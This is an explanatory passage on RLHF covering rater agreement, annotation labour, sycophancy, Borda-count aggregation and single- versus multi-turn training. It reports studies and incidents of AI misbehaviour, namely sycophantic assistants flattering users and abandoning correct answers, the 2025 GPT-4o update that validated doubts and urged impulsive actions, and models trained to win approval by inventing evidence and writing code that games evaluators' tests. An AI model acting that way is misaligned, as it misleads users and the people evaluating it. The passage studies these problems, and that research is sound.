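| Anthropic's crowdworkers with its researchers | about 63% | Bai and colleagues |

On summaries, the trained raters agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another. For a task like this, "non-expert" is a misleading term for people who have had training, regular feedback and detailed instructions. Anthropic's lower agreement rate may be partly due to its lighter supervision. InstructGPT's held-out raters had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did. This comparison gives no evidence that screening made raters more consistent, although one group may have ranked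 replies that were easier to tell apart.

Raters agree less often when the replies are similar. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a person. Meta's raters also recorded how strongly they preferred the reply they chose. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted their choice 80.7% of the time when they called one reply significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Raters may therefore agree less as a model improves, because more of its replies are good.

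Disagreement can come from mistakes or from real differences in taste. To see what the figures imply, suppose that every pair contains a better reply and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, which implies that each picked the better reply with probability $p$ of about 0.83. A majority vote of three raters would then be right about 92% of the time. If the researchers also picked the better reply 83% of the time, the vote would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. Taking the majority of three raters actually increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

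If people had instead agreed completely on 44% of the pairs and chosen at random on the rest, they would also have agreed 72% of the time, but voting would not have helped. Voting did help, so the disagreement was not all guesswork between equally good replies. However, the first calculation works equally well if 83% of people really prefer one reply and 17% prefer the other, and voting removes minority preferences as well as mistakes. When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that they had often overlooked something, though discussion can also lead people to adopt each other's preferences.

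Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, to save money. This does limited harm because a reward model learns from thousands of judgments and random mistakes partly cancel out, although averaging can't correct a mistake that most raters share. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers who supplied its training data did. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that selecting for high agreement may even be counterproductive, since a model may learn only superficial lessons from pairs everyone agrees on.

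Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward models learn the habits of particular raters. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained on the rankings of four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the raters used in training and 69.6% on the others. The gap is less than three points, so most of what the models learned must have been common to the contractors. But those contractors had all passed the same screening test and asked the same researchers about difficult cases, so the result is little evidence of how well the models reflect anyone else's preferences. The researchers also conveyed their own priorities through their instructions. They told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

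Meta's raters agreed much more about safety than about helpfulness. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which two models they were comparing for helpfulness. It averaged 0.92 when they judged whether Llama 2's chat models had broken safety rules. This may be partly because violations were rare, since agreement was lower for models that broke the rules more often.

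### Who does the work now

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 people who had been helping to train its chatbot, Grok. They made up a third of its data annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025), which relays reporting by Business Insider. The company told staff that it wanted fewer generalist "AI tutors" and more specialists. It planned to expand the specialist team tenfold, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). By specialists, xAI meant people with deep knowledge of subjects such as science, technology and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The night before the layoffs, the company had asked staff to take tests in areas including coding, finance and medicine. The expansion may have stalled, since Miller (2026),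 in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported that xAI had paused specialist recruitment by early June.

Other companies also pay for expertise. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles, with categories for domain experts, coding, and mathematics and science alongside ordinary annotation. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour. Pay varies widely even within a field. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives advertised rates of $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. These advertisements show what work companies want to pay for, but not how many people they hire or whether those people write demonstrations, rank replies or do something else.

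Some projects still use people without specialist knowledge, but check them more closely. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, recruited annotators through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The annotators compared two responses and explained their preference in writing. A language model then flagged vague or careless explanations, and the researchers reviewed annotators with many flags. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, had people other than the experts do much of the ranking, but accepted only annotators who agreed closely enough with the experts' labels. In one part of the project, annotators held live conversations of 4 to 10 turns and chose between the models' replies as they went.

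Open recipes have gone further and used models to rank the replies. For Tülu 3, the developers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate replies on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, then turned the ratings into preference pairs. For Olmo 3, the developers paired replies from a stronger and a weaker model and always treated the stronger model's reply as the preferred one, so they didn't need a judge.

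A model's labels are cheap, but they don't always match people's. In a 2023 test by Meta, GPT-4 agreed with Meta's raters about which reply was more helpful 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the reward model trained on those raters' choices. Models have improved greatly since then. Still, if one model labels every pair and tends to favour long replies, that preference will affect the whole dataset, and collecting more labels from the same model won't average it out.

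## What does a model learn from raters who cannot check its answers?

A reward model learns which replies raters choose, but its training data usually don't record why. The choices carry information about correctness if raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, raters have to go by what they can see, such as tone, length, or whether the reply fits what they already believe.

Suppose a model writes one confident and one hesitant reply to a question about a drug dose, and raters with no medical training choose the confident one 70% of the time, whichever is right. A reward model fitted to these choices scores confident replies about 0.85 higher (the logarithm of 70/30), whether or not they are correct. Reinforcement learning then makes confident replies more common.

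People sometimes overlook errors in AI answers, even on subjects they are studying. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a trial in which students received AI feedback on their solutions to physics problems. Two people who checked the feedback found errors in 13 of 64 cases. Students who received correct feedback rated its correctness at 4.3 on average, and those who received incorrect feedback rated it at 4.0. Only two students mentioned an error. Only nine of these ratings were for incorrect feedback, which is too few to reliably detect a modest difference.

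### Confidence and perceived accuracy

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how different errors affect a rater's overall judgment. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A different group rated the quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

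The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. They also checked a sample of the replies for errors. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and missed the most errors in assertive replies. Cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought cautious replies contained more.

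Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because better replies sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The models also differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF made Llama 2 more assertive.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

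To see whether raters encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model using only these features predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

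A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

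Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such a bias worse. They start from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the SFT model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction, and $\beta$ is 1. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of 2.72, which raises its probability to 40%. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, it reaches 65%. If corrections score one point more instead, with $\beta$ at 1, agreement falls to 8%. Real scores vary within each group, so agreement rises only if the average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for agreeing replies than for corrections. A few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones in that average.

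Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The same training can therefore make a model less sycophantic on one subject and more sycophantic on another.

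*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters prefer agreement less strongly and less uniformly than the early studies implied. The researchers used a language model to grade replies in three sets of human comparisons, and counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, which drew its annotators from five countries.

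Much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. For those claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The three projects had different raters, prompts and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference.

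Much of a model's sycophancy may also come from earlier stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, on three measures of sycophancy after each stage. The models' scores after SFT were already at least 92% of their scores after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On a test of how far models flatter people who ask for advice, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% after pretraining, 74.5% after SFT and 73.7% after preference tuning.

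This is good evidence that models can learn sycophancy by imitation, but it provides little evidence about human raters, because the preference data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 came largely from other models. Yang and colleagues also point out that advanced models, which had been through preference tuning, wrote a sizable share of the SFT examples. Human preferences could have shaped those models and reached the smaller ones through those examples. The smaller models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

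### Wrong answers that win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the story. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each.

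For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for that problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their answers more often and judged them less accurately. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

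| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full test set. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

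For a while this was the main experimental evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and found that the setup differed greatly from ordinary RLHF. The reward models for the reading task weren't given the story. The model in training was given only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have recognised a correct answer.

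The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the whole story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human evaluation or either of the other two settings. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

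A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents.

The original result is best read as an extreme case, in which the reward contains almost no information about the truth. The model became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, as the dose example would lead us to expect. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how much misleading behavior ordinary training produces. Their result suggests that when the model and its judge both have the evidence, giving correct answers can be the easiest way for the model to score well.

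### One score for raters who disagree

Even careful raters may want or know different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

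The reason can be seen in the Bradley–Terry loss. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$. If raters compare every pair equally often, the loss is at its minimum when, for each reply $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right side is the Borda count before dividing by the number of opponents. The left side is the total that the reward model predicts, and a reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted total. The scores therefore rank the replies by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

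The following example adapts one from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Students ask a chatbot how to pay for college, and 80% of them come from higher-income families. One reply covers merit scholarships, another explains the Pell Grant (a US government grant for low-income students), and a third describes private loans. The middle columns show each group's satisfaction out of 10.

| Reply | Higher-income (80%) | Lower-income (20%) | Average satisfaction | Borda count |
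|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit scholarships | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| Pell Grant | 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Private loans | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 0 |

The Pell Grant reply has the highest average satisfaction, but the scholarship reply gets the highest reward because it wins 80% of its comparisons with the grant reply and all of those with the loan reply. Training would then make the chatbot mention the grant less often. The comparisons show which reply each student prefers but not by how much, so they omit that higher-income students prefer the scholarship reply by one point while lower-income students prefer the grant reply by seven.

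The Borda count can also differ from majority rule. Suppose three of five raters rank the replies A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, averaging 70%, so B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A. The winner can therefore depend on which other replies are in the comparison.

If hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every reply, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, however many it has.

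A rater's expertise can also be hidden context. If one rater in five knows that a dose is dangerous and the other four prefer the reply that recommends it, the reward model treats the expert's objection as a minority taste. Measuring how often raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because the four who are wrong agree with each other.

As a partial remedy, the researchers trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply. They tested these models on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which criterion each rater had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Scoring each reply by the low end of its predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at predicting which reply raters found more helpful fell only from 68.2%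 to 66.2%. A wide range shows that raters disagree, but people still have to find out why and decide whose view should count.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

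The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI said that this feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight. It didn't publish a test that separated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

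The checks before release depended on similar signals. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release.

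The people clicking these buttons were users reacting to replies about their own lives, whereas paid raters usually judge replies to someone else's request or to one they made up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour a reply that shares it.

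### Giving the judge more help

One response is to have a model point out possible errors, since confirming an error is often easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques to read. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticise code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

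Wen and colleagues note that most research of this kind had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues had. Raters still have to decide whether a criticism is right. For the drug dose, a critique that cites a prescribing guide gives a non-expert something to check, but a bare statement that the dose is too high only adds a second claim the rater can't verify. If the critic misses the error, the rater may trust the reply more than before.

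Another approach is to have specialists write what a good answer must contain. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models handle health questions, 262 physicians helped write criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a language model checks each reply against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses similar criteria as a reward for reinforcement learning in medicine and science, but language models wrote them, using reference answers as a guide.

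A rubric lets a specialist's knowledge apply to thousands of replies the specialist never reads. It also lets a grader judge whether a reply gives the right dose separately from how confident it sounds. But it covers only the points its author thought of, and someone has to decide how much each is worth. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, two easy tests acted as a rubric that was too short, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The grading model must also be able to tell whether a reply meets each criterion, which may take expertise.

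Written principles are more general than rubrics because developers can have an AI judge apply a rule such as "prefer the more truthful reply" to any prompt. Even a simple instruction can help. Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic replies when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the text it was scoring.

The wording of an AI judge's instructions can also do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that sound desirable but might lead a judge to reward agreement, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points on average, while values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The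 effect was modest even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. But a developer could easily include "be supportive" in a list of principles, and would have to read the model's replies to find out whether the judge was rewarding support or just agreement.

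## In what sense is the method single-turn, and why was it built that way?

"Single-turn" can describe a method's data, its labels or its objective. Data are single-turn when each prompt is one message with no earlier conversation. A label is single-turn when the rater judges one reply without seeing how the user responds to it. An objective is single-turn when the reward for a reply depends only on that reply's score, whatever happens later in the conversation. Many published recipes train on conversations but label and reward one reply at a time.

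InstructGPT was close to single-turn throughout. Only about 8% of the prompts in its ranking data were chat. Ouyang and colleagues call the setting for reinforcement learning a "bandit environment", which supplies a random customer prompt, takes one reply, returns a reward and ends the episode. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, where each pull of the lever is independent of the last. This setting is a contextual bandit because the model gets some information, the prompt, before it chooses a reply.

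A chat prompt fits this setting because it includes the earlier messages, so the model can learn to answer a follow-up question well. But the model can't learn from the reward how its first reply affects the user's follow-up, because by then the first reply is just text in the prompt.

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it with its trainers' conversations, but the rankings still covered one message at a time.

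Anthropic's data from 2022 consist entirely of conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn, making about four comparisons in a typical conversation. They made each choice before writing their next message. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, so they never saw how it would have gone after the rejected one.

For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues extracted the prompts from these comparisons and had the policy write one reply to each. They call a full conversation a "trajectory" and each reply a "timestep", which are terms for problems with many steps, but in their procedure each prompt gets one reply and one score. Long histories did not make the scores much worse, since the reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices only slightly better at the first turn than later, and its accuracy was nearly constant after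 that.

### The bandit and the conversation

Let $x_1$ be the user's first message, $y_1$ the model's reply, $x_2$ the user's next message, and so on up to turn $H$, which is called the horizon. Before each reply, the model has the conversation so far, $s_h = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_h)$. This is the state, and the reply $y_h$ is the action. The user then writes a new message, which depends on everything before it:

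$$x_{h+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of each message the user might write. The next state is the old one with the model's reply and the user's new message added. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the situation where the next action takes place. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, use this formulation, with one reward $R$ for the finished conversation. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

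$$\mathbb{E}_{\,x_1,\;\; y_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_h),\;\; x_{h+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)}\big[ R(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_H, y_H) \big]$$

A bandit is the special case $H = 1$. The user speaks once, the model replies once, and $T$ disappears. To apply a bandit method to recorded conversations, developers usually treat everything up to the last user message as one long prompt and optimise only the final reply. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recorded histories, and leaving out the KL penalty, training then maximises

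$$\mathbb{E}_{\,s \sim \mathcal{D},\;\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[ r(s, y) \big]$$

In RLHF, no user responds to the model's completion. Prompts come from a dataset, and "the completion does not define the next prompt". Lambert lists this as one of the main differences between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning.

The apartment manager's conversation about the water notice would become three training examples. The first prompt contains only the request. The second contains the request, the long page and the complaint about its length. The third adds the two-sentence version and the reminder about the hours. Even if training taught the model to write a short first draft, the second prompt would still contain the long page, so the short draft would get no credit for making the complaint unnecessary.

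InstructGPT's PPO assigned credit to individual tokens, so it was sequential within each reply. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a single reply can be described as a Markov decision process, with each token as an action. The environment then only adds the token to the text. An opening sentence can earn credit for making a good ending possible, but not for anything that happens after the reply ends. A conversation differs because someone else writes part of the text, and the model can influence that person's messages but can't choose them.

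The same distinction applies to tests. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, calls a test static if its conversation histories are fixed in advance and interactive if the model's reply changes what it is told next. It classes MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, and similar tests as largely static. A model can therefore do well on a multi-turn test without showing that its replies help the rest of the conversation.

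### Histories from another model

In the conversation formula, the model's own earlier replies help produce each state. In the bandit formula, the states come from $\mathcal{D}$, where a different model or a person wrote the earlier replies. Training on these states creates covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model receives in training and in use.

Suppose the assistant's drafts in $\mathcal{D}$ are mostly a paragraph long, so the model is trained mainly to revise paragraphs. If it tends to write full pages itself, users will ask it to shorten pages, which it has rarely been trained to do. Similarly, if the recorded replies are mostly good, the model gets little training in continuing after a bad one, and each mistake it makes takes it further from its training data. Researchers had already studied this problem in imitation learning, where a program copies an expert and ends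 up in situations the expert never encountered.

Having the current model write the final reply does not solve the problem, since the history is still old. Gao and colleagues tested how much the history matters by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in two ways, both of which rewarded only the last reply. In one, the history came from recorded dialogues. In the other, it came from a conversation between the current model and a simulated user, played by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the original one in 500 new conversations with the simulated user.

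They repeated the test with three algorithms: DPO, RLOO (a reinforcement learning method), and REBEL (which fits differences in reward). The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model, first with recorded histories and then with the model's own.

| Algorithm | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 48.4% → 46.2% | 42.6% → 46.2% | 44.3% → 48.0% |
| DPO | 56.2% → 56.8% | 48.8% → 52.4% | 51.6% → 53.7% |
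| REBEL | 60.0% → 55.2% | 48.4% → 57.8% | 51.5% → 54.2% |

The model's own histories gave no consistent advantage at turn 1, where there are no earlier replies that could be unfamiliar. At turn 5, they helped with all three algorithms, as covariate shift would predict. But with 500 conversations, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so only the REBEL gain at turn 5 is clearly larger than chance. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the simulated user, because the new histories used the same simulated user as the test, while the recorded ones contained the dataset's user messages.

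Another of their experiments avoids this problem by taking the user's questions from the datasets in both cases, so only the assistant's earlier replies differ. Using the model's own replies raised the win rate by 3 points on the UltraInteract dataset with both RLOO and REBEL, but by only about half a point on Anthropic's conversations. The shift seems real but modest in these tests, and it depends on how much the recorded replies differ from the model's own.

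Developers can reduce the mismatch without changing the objective by collecting new conversations as the model changes. About once a week for roughly five weeks, Bai and colleagues updated the models that crowdworkers talked to. They did this to get comparisons between better replies, but it also made the conversation histories more like those the latest model would produce.

The replies raters choose also affect the conversation histories. In the harm-testing part of Anthropic's project, crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply at each turn, which steered the conversation towards further harm. Bai and colleagues say their models therefore never learned to give sophisticated responses to harmful requests beyond the first turn. They recommended that others continue the conversation from the better reply.

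### Answer now or ask first?

Even with perfectly familiar histories, a reply in single-turn training gets no credit for what it leads to. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action including its consequences is written $Q$. For a conversation,

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[ R \;\big|\; s_h,\, y_h,\, \text{then replies from } \pi \big]$$

which is the expected reward for the whole conversation if the model gives reply $y_h$ now and follows its usual policy afterwards. If a rater's score for each reply matched $Q$, training one reply at a time would work well. It is a standard result that a policy can't get worse on average by shifting, in every state, towards actions with higher $Q$. The difficulty is that a rater sees only the reply.

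Suppose a user asks an assistant to "write a reference for Maya". In 60% of such cases Maya is applying for a job, and in 40% she is trying to rent a flat. The right letter scores 1, the wrong letter scores 0, and each extra turn subtracts 0.1. If the assistant asks which letter the user wants, it gets the letter right 95% of the time. If it guesses wrong and the user complains, its second letter is right half the time.

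Judged on the spot, a letter for the job is worth 0.6 and a question is worth nothing, because it isn't a letter. Over the whole conversation, the values are

$$Q(\text{answer}) = 0.6 + 0.4 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.76$$

$$Q(\text{ask}) = 0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85$$

Asking is better, but a judgment of the first reply alone favours answering.

Whether answering is better than asking depends on how well the model takes correction. If it recovers from a wrong guess with probability $\rho$, answering is worth $0.6 + 0.4(\rho - 0.1)$, or $0.56 + 0.4\rho$. This exceeds 0.85, the value of asking, when $\rho$ is above 72.5%, so the model should ask unless it is good at revising its work. The more likely one reading is, the less there is to gain from asking. With readings split 75/25, answering is better once recovery exceeds 50%. With a 90/10 split, answering is better even if the model never recovers.

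So no fixed rule about questions gives the right label. A rater would need to know how likely each reading is, how users respond to questions, and how well this particular model uses their answers, which changes during training.

Comparisons would turn the on-the-spot judgment into a reward. Suppose raters have the same mix of purposes as users, and each prefers the letter they want to a question, and a question to the wrong letter. The 60% who want a job letter then choose it over the question, and a reward model scores it $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher. Raters who have to guess what someone else meant may favour the job letter even more, because they may all guess the more likely meaning. InstructGPT's contractors had to guess in this way. Ouyang and colleagues told them to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, which probably removed some of the prompts for which a question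 would have been the best reply.

Lang and colleagues argue that raters should compare whole conversations. Users normally want a direct answer, but when a chatbot lacks the necessary information, asking for details might be better. They say it is very hard for a rater to know which is better without seeing how the user reacts to the question and how the chatbot uses the answer. They also give the example of a seller whose opening price is too high, which may look bad by itself but be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

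A per-reply label lacks information, but raters won't necessarily always reward guessing. They know from experience that a clarifying question can save time, and instructions can remind them of this. Anthropic's crowdworkers knew what they wanted, so they could tell when a reply had misunderstood them. But none of them could observe whether the model would make good use of their answer to a question.

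Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested whether judging a reply by the turn that follows it changes what a model learns. They suspected that judging each reply on its own leads raters to prefer "complete but presumptuous answers" to clarifying questions. They used real search queries for which several annotators had supplied answers, and treated each answer as what a different user wanted. When the model asked a question, a simulated user replied based on what they wanted, and the model then gave its final answer. The preferred first reply was the one that led to the right answer for the most users. Ties were broken in favor of direct answers, to discourage needless questions.

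They compared these labels with standard ones on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,960 test questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The new labels raised F1, which measures how well the model's answers match the ones users wanted, by 4–5%. In a version where the model could choose whether to ask, it decided correctly about 3% more often. Training still optimised one reply to one prompt, so a developer can get some of the benefit of looking ahead by changing only the labels. But the gains were small, the users were simulated, and every answer was a few words long. With a long document such as a reference letter, a wrong guess would waste more of the user's time.

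### Why label one reply at a time?

InstructGPT took its one-reply setup from earlier work on summarisation, and it suited most of the requests OpenAI's customers were sending at the time. There are also practical reasons to keep this setup even when the data are conversations.

Comparisons are easiest to interpret when both replies follow the same history. Anything that makes the prompt easy or hard then affects both replies and cancels out in the Bradley–Terry loss. Two conversations that begin with different replies soon contain different user messages too. A rater may then prefer one finished conversation because of the assistant's first reply, a later reply, or a user who happened to explain the problem better.

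Per-reply labels also get more comparisons out of the same conversations. Anthropic's first dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, about four per conversation, so they came from roughly 11,000 conversations. If raters had instead compared whole conversations in pairs with the same opening, the same number of conversations would have produced only 5,500 comparisons, and each would have taken much longer to read.

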